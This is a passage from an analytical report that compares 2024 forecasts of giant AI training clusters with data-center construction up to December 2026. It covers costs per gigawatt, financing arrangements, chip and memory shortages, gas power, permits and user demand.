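The largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2.7 GW of facility power, two thirds of what yearly doubling requires and a little over a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) had projected a higher 3.3 GW by late 2027. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would have made it a $100 billion campus in time to meet Amodei's forecast. In October 2026, Epoch AI also cut the projected computing capacity of another large project, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents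 to 2.3 million.

A list of sites under construction misses projects that companies have yet to start. Some of those projects can matter within two years, since xAI took about 15 months to go from buying a warehouse to roughly a gigawatt. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That forecast may still be right, but Colossus 2 has since grown by a third.

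At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion campus would have 2.63 GW of IT power. Colossus 2 added about 1 GW in the 13 months to the end of November 2026, or 75 MW a month. At that pace it would reach 2.63 GW in about June 2028. To get there by the end of 2027, the date in Amodei's forecast, it would have to add 107 MW a month. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an expansion of nearly 2 GW at Colossus 2 in just under a year, which would be fast enough. But if construction there costs as little as SpaceX says, $100 billion would buy about 3.5 GW, which the site would not reach until 2029 at the pace so far.

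Whether a campus passes $100 billion could depend more on the price of the next generation of chips than on the pace of building. At Nvidia's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, Hyperion's first phase would cost $118 billion and Shackelford $120 billion. At Bernstein's figure of $39.5 billion for the same generation, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $107 billion and the others less than $100 billion. One campus seems likely to pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, so Amodei's date of 2027 is probably slightly too early.

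Aschenbrenner's forecast of 10 million H100-equivalents for 2028 is more likely to come true than his forecast of 10 GW. At Shackelford's efficiency, 10 million would need only 3.9 GW of IT power and cost about $146 billion, close to the $150 billion that his price assumptions imply. If growth continued at the rate Epoch AI measured, the largest campus would have about 11 million H100-equivalents in August 2028. But the largest sites now under construction would have 4 to 5 million, so reaching 10 million would require a project at least twice their size.

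Contracts are much larger than the sites under construction, but most spread the capacity over several places or lack a firm date. Oracle's 4.5 GW contract with OpenAI covers four campuses. SpaceX's target for 2027 rose from 10 GW to about 13 GW within two months, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect some of that capacity to be at its Starbase rocket site in Texas, far from Memphis. They consider the target possible but compare it to everything Google built between 1999 and 2026. If SpaceX succeeds, its total fleet will be larger than Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster a year early, but it may not have a single cluster of that size.

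The 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 and Meta's planned 5 GW at Hyperion are better matches. Spending on either would pass $100 billion well before completion, but neither has enough documented progress to count toward the forecast for 2028.

Scoring the Stargate plan of March 2024 also depends on who builds the machine. Microsoft delivered the fourth phase on time. Fairwater Wisconsin is also the closest successor to the fifth phase, the $100 billion machine due in 2028. But Microsoft now expects to open only the second building there that year. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings would have 737 MW and cost $27.9 billion. Unless Microsoft sharply speeds up its plans, this part of the forecast will fail.

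OpenAI may get computing on that scale from other companies. Abilene and Shackelford are 20 km apart, and together they would have 2.2 GW of IT power and 4.6 million H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $84 billion. Adding the 672 MW that Microsoft is building next to Abilene brings the total cost to about $110 billion. A short fiber link could connect these sites, but they would have different owners and users. They would not fulfil the original plan, though the sources for that plan were roughly right about how much computing OpenAI would want by 2028.

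### The trillion-dollar cluster due around 2030

A trillion dollars buys only about 17 to 26 GW, so a company could build Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster without coming near his 100 GW. If Colossus 2's facility power doubled every year from 1.7 GW, it would reach about 28 GW at the end of 2030 and cost roughly $0.8 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Growth rates alone therefore do not rule out the trillion-dollar cluster.

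Money is a much tighter limit. If the consensus forecast is right, the largest cloud companies will spend about $4.5 trillion from 2027 to 2030, and a trillion-dollar cluster would cost 22% of that. Colossus 2 has cost about 4% of what the four companies in the spending table spent or planned to spend in 2025 and 2026. The same share of $4.5 trillion would be roughly $185 billion, which is close to the $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030. Their figure covers only hardware, however.

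One campus could take a larger share than that. OpenAI's leased 10 GW campus would cost $300 billion to $400 billion, and Aschenbrenner expected spending to become more concentrated. But his table put total AI investment in 2030 at $8 trillion, so a trillion-dollar cluster would be only an eighth of it. If the largest cloud companies' total capital expenditure levels off at $1.2 trillion a year, the same cluster would take all of it for ten months.

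Pilz and colleagues projected a power demand of 9 GW at one site in 2030, and noted that this would exceed the demand of any existing industrial facility. A trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 would therefore probably have to be a network of campuses.

A trillion-dollar fleet is more plausible than a single campus of that value. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that fleet would be worth about $360 billion. Two more doublings would bring it to 48 GW and $1.4 trillion at the end of 2029, but the second would require one company to add about $720 billion of equipment in a single year. That is more than 60% of the consensus forecast for spending by all the largest cloud companies. A fleet may therefore not reach a trillion dollars until 2030 or later, and a single campus seems very unlikely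 to reach that value by then.

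## Why some clusters came early and others late

A lack of electricity delayed these clusters more than a lack of money or chips did. xAI reached a gigawatt quickly because it generated its own power from gas, while a dozen of Meta's tents in Ohio looked finished in August 2026 but had no working power plant. Money mostly determined how many campuses companies could build at once, and until 2026 they had enough that a shortage seldom stopped a project.

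### Money

At first, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for most of their building with profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. A company that pays from its own income doesn't have to convince a lender, so it can order chips and generators as soon as it has a site. But the four companies' capital expenditure more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. In Fortune (2026), the analyst Gil Luria summarized what shareholders were telling the companies: "you're taking all your cash and all your cash flow and investing it".

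Meta's free cash flow fell 91% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) reported that free cash flow was negative at both Meta and Alphabet by the end of October. Oracle's had turned negative earlier.

The same article gives Bloomberg's count of what these five companies have promised to spend, which is over $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The count includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for licensed content, and leaves out existing debt and leases that have already begun. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported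 a similar total from Morgan Stanley, about $3 trillion for seven companies including Nvidia, on top of $770 billion of debt and leases already on their balance sheets.

These totals are of little use for predicting when any campus will open. Nearly half of Meta's commitments are for data center leases that have not started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. If Meta paid $400 billion evenly over 30 years, it would pay about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

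The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, concluded in April 2026 that data centers had become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the pace of building now depends partly on investors' mood. Companies raise the extra money by selling bonds, borrowing from investment funds (known as private credit), and getting other investors to own the buildings.

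Abilene shows how such an arrangement works:

1. The developer Crusoe and its investors set up a separate company to own the eight buildings.
2. Oracle agreed to rent them for 15 years. Its promise to pay gave lenders a reason to trust a project run by a much smaller company.
3. The new company borrowed about $10 billion against the project, added about $5 billion from its investors, and paid for construction.
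4. As each building was finished, Oracle filled it with chips that it had bought itself.
5. OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing, Oracle pays rent to the owner of the buildings, and the owner repays its lenders.

Oracle therefore avoided about $15 billion of upfront cost, two fifths of the estimated $36 billion for the whole campus. If the owner needs to recover 13% of the buildings' cost each year, as Epoch AI assumes, the rent would be about $2 billion a year. Oracle can spend the money it saves on chips. It is also trying to pay less upfront for the chips by asking suppliers to let it pay later and customers to pay in advance. Meta's joint venture for Hyperion uses the same approach, with Meta as the tenant.

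The last step is the weak point, because all the other payments depend on OpenAI's. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fulfil. Some of their suppliers also invest in them. Amazon and Google, for example, design AI chips, own shares in Anthropic and rent computing to it. When a supplier invests $1 billion and its customer spends the money on the supplier's computing, the supplier gets $1 billion of revenue and a larger order book, but no outside user has paid anything. This can get a campus built years before ordinary sales would justify it, but a single startup's failure to raise money could also stop several campuses at once.

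xAI announced a running cluster of 100,000 chips before any of the four richer companies did, despite a large operating loss. Large profits from other businesses therefore don't explain which company built fastest. A shortage of money has stopped or shrunk few projects so far. The clearest case is the dropped expansion at Abilene, where financing talks dragged on, although OpenAI's changing needs also played a part. Microsoft withdrew from the original Stargate plan because of its spending priorities, not a lack of money, since its total spending kept rising.

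### Chips

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging limits the supply of finished AI chips, no matter how many processors TSMC can make. The IEA describes a memory shortage that developed between late 2025 and April 2026 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. A chart in its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes memory and packaging among the bottlenecks that take years to clear.

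Memory prices affect the cost of a cluster less than headlines suggest. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks holds about 256,000 GPUs with 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory each, or 74 million GB in total. This memory would cost $3.5 billion at the $48 per gigabyte that Bernstein assumed in June 2026, and $2.3 billion at its October price of $30.60. The difference of about $1.3 billion is only 3% of the cost of a gigawatt. Ordinary memory and storage add to the cost, but a funded project can usually absorb price changes of this size. Running out of memory would be worse, because the racks would arrive late.

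New chip generations take a long time to reach large clusters. Nvidia presented the B200 in March 2024, and the first big campuses designed around that generation started up in September and October 2025. xAI avoided the wait by doubling Colossus 1 with older H100s and H200s in February 2025. The prospect of a better chip can also contribute to a project's cancellation, as it did with the Abilene expansion.

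Once the new chips arrived, though, their efficiency did much to keep clusters on the 2024 schedule. Colossus 1 opened with 1.39 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kW. At Colossus 1's efficiency, Colossus 2's 1,246 MW would have supported only about 900,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.475 million. It would have fallen short of the one million that Aschenbrenner projected for 2026, despite having more power than he expected.

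The chip shortage has probably not limited the largest clusters much. Colossus 2's computing capacity equals about 7% of the combined capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so a company willing to pay could fill the world's largest site without taking most of the supply. The shortage affects smaller customers more, through high rents on short contracts. It may become a bigger problem for the largest clusters if several of the multi-gigawatt campuses planned for 2028 need chips at the same time.

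### Power

A developer that wants grid power usually applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load. If they can't, the developer waits for a new substation, a transmission line or both. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reported that projects totaling more than 2,500 GW were waiting for grid connections worldwide. That number includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so it doesn't measure unmet demand from AI. According to the IEA, better use of existing lines and changes in regulation could free enough capacity for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the more advanced projects.

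The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of a little over half a gigawatt each, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). 东方财富网 pointed out that the total is roughly the peak electricity demand of the United Kingdom. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than the whole local grid now supplies at its peak, and many of those plans will fail or shrink.

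In its 2025 report on AI and energy, the IEA estimated that about a fifth of planned data center projects were at risk of delay, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. The agency's later forecasts suggest that physical limits are still holding back construction. In April 2026 it expected the largest technology companies' capital expenditure to rise by 75% that year, but its forecast for data centers' electricity use in 2030 stayed close to the previous year's, at 950 TWh. In November it raised the forecast only slightly, to about 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). More expensive equipment could explain part of the gap between spending and electricity use, but the IEA says bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely.

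The time from the start of work to the first running chips shows the importance of electrical power at individual sites. For Colossus 2, this time is measured from the purchase of the warehouse.

| Site | Start | First chips running | Months | Building | Early power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 | old factory | mobile gas generators |
| Colossus 2 | March 2025 | October 2025 | 7 | existing warehouse | gas turbines nearby |
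| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | new | existing substation |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | new | grid |
| Prometheus, northern tents | June 2025 | not by the end of August 2026 | over 14 | tents | new gas plants |

Meta used tents to save time, but the power plants for them were not ready, so the tents had already taken almost as long as the permanent buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle. By contrast, xAI's generators let Colossus 1 start before TVA had approved its grid supply.

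A data center powered by on-site gas has no grid to fall back on when a turbine breaks down or needs maintenance, so the IEA calculates that it has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. The load is also unusually hard to follow, because an AI data center's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Batteries smooth out these swings, and the IEA thinks data centers could have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

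Installing surplus turbines still makes financial sense if it saves enough time. A site with 1 GW of IT power needs roughly 1.3 GW in total, so a 50% surplus means an extra 0.65 GW of turbines. At the $1 billion per gigawatt that Aschenbrenner assumed for gas plants in 2024, the surplus costs $650 million. Epoch AI puts the annualized cost of such a site's equipment and buildings at $7.8 billion, or $650 million a month. The surplus therefore pays for itself if it gets a finished campus running one month earlier, or three months earlier if turbines cost three times what Aschenbrenner assumed.

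Gas turbines are hard to get. Worldwide orders rose by 70% in 2025, and buyers can now wait several years. For that reason, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for large sites. It found that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned for US data centers had begun clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. xAI got around the shortage partly by renting turbines, and Vantage ordered hundreds of smaller gas engines for Shackelford, but rental turbines and smaller engines are also in limited supply.

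Transformers are another bottleneck. Every large site needs them to lower the voltage of electricity from the grid or a power plant, and the new racks increase demands on the equipment. The power AI servers draw in a given space rose 11-fold from 2020 to 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. Some newer power electronics also depend on materials from a few producers, notably China, and trade restrictions have already affected some of those materials.

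Power is sometimes scheduled to arrive before the chips. At Meta's Hyperion site, new power stations for the first 1.8 GW were due about 13 months before the first chips. Meta may have chosen this order, since an idle power station costs much less than an idle building full of chips.

### Construction and consent

Reusing an existing building saves more time than any other construction method in the table. xAI needed four and seven months for its first chips in Memphis, while the new buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took 16 months. Reusing buildings explains only part of the difference, because xAI also started with its own generators. But few warehouses are big enough for a gigawatt, so the largest campuses planned for 2028 mostly need new buildings.

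There is much less evidence about labor. A large site needs thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other specialists, often in a sparsely populated area. SpaceX may have had trouble housing them in Southaven, since it tried to buy nearby homes, but there is no documented case of a worker shortage delaying any of the main campuses. Weather probably had only a small effect, since the outages in Abilene's first winter lasted days, while its later buildings were months late.

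Permits matter most when one missing approval blocks the power supply, as with the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which can't operate until it is built. The legal dispute over permits for xAI's turbines in Memphis has not yet delayed the company much, because it ran the turbines while the dispute continued and would have to stop only if a court ordered it to.

Local opposition has grown quickly. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count as relayed by Political Wire, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

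These votes came too late to explain which clusters were running by December. They could slow later ones, because a developer that loses a site has to find another with land and power, and may have to join a new queue for a grid connection. But companies can move to places that want them. Louisiana has welcomed Hyperion, and Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft buildings in January 2026. A few dozen local defeats need not reduce the number of large campuses if enough towns with good grid connections still approve them.

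The complaint that data centers raise other customers' utility bills is right in some places and wrong in others. The IEA explains that a large new customer can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because the fixed cost of lines and power stations is spread over more electricity. Where capacity is tight, the utility has to build more, and other customers may pay part of the cost. This risk is greater when a data center reserves a bigger connection than it uses at first, since the utility may invest for demand that arrives late or never. Charging data centers directly for such investments would remove part of the reason people oppose the data centers.

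### Demand from users

In 2024, the main reason given for building the largest planned clusters was to train models. Since then, serving users has become at least as strong a motive. It accounted for roughly two thirds of the growth in OpenAI's computing costs between 2024 and 2025, although the figures for the two years come from different estimates.

The IEA reports that the main model providers' active users tripled in about a year while their revenue grew fivefold, so revenue per user rose by about two thirds. This growth required more chips partly because of agents and reasoning models. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, but these newer uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

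Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its total computing bill, including research, so customers were in effect paying for its training runs too. The cloud companies have also benefited. TweakTown notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have reported strong growth in their cloud businesses.

This is not enough to justify all the building. Bain & Co, a consulting firm cited in *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, and sceptics can still point to the gap between revenue and spending. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to keep raising money to meet their commitments, so part of the cloud companies' order backlog reflects these two customers' forecasts of their own sales.

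User demand is also a better reason to build a large fleet than a large cluster. Each request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can serve users from many medium-sized sites, while a training run benefits from having many chips close together. Demand does make a giant cluster less risky to build, because an owner with no training run that needs the whole site can rent out the rest, as SpaceX did when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. A company can then build for the largest run it might want to do without having to recover the site's cost from that run.

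### What the forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner named electricity as the biggest physical obstacle, and the record up to December 2026 supports him. Pilz and colleagues also called power the main obstacle in 2025. Aschenbrenner expected companies to turn to natural gas, and most of the largest new campuses have done so in some form.

He was also right that memory and packaging would cause more trouble than the supply of processors. He considered both shortages near-term, but the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until more than three years after his essay was published.

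He was wrong about the order in which revenue and investment would come. He argued that once a company earned $100 billion a year from AI, the largest technology companies would be willing to invest hundreds of billions each. Amazon and Alphabet each planned to spend more than $200 billion in 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year and OpenAI's had been about $25 billion in the spring. Google and Microsoft may earn more from AI than they disclose, but investors did not wait to see $100 billion. Cahn and Covello expected a lack of revenue to be the main limit on spending. Cahn was right that revenue would lag far behind, but this has not yet stopped the building.

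Aschenbrenner's largest error may turn out to be his estimate of how quickly the gas power he recommended could be built. He allowed about two years to build the power stations for a 100 GW cluster, while noting that turbines would be harder to get than gas. The IEA's upper estimate for on-site gas power at all the world's data centers in 2030 is 27 GW. It also expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centers by then, with AI accounting for roughly three quarters of the new investment. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, AI's share, about $3 trillion, would build 75 to 100 GW worldwide, about as much as he forecast for a single cluster.
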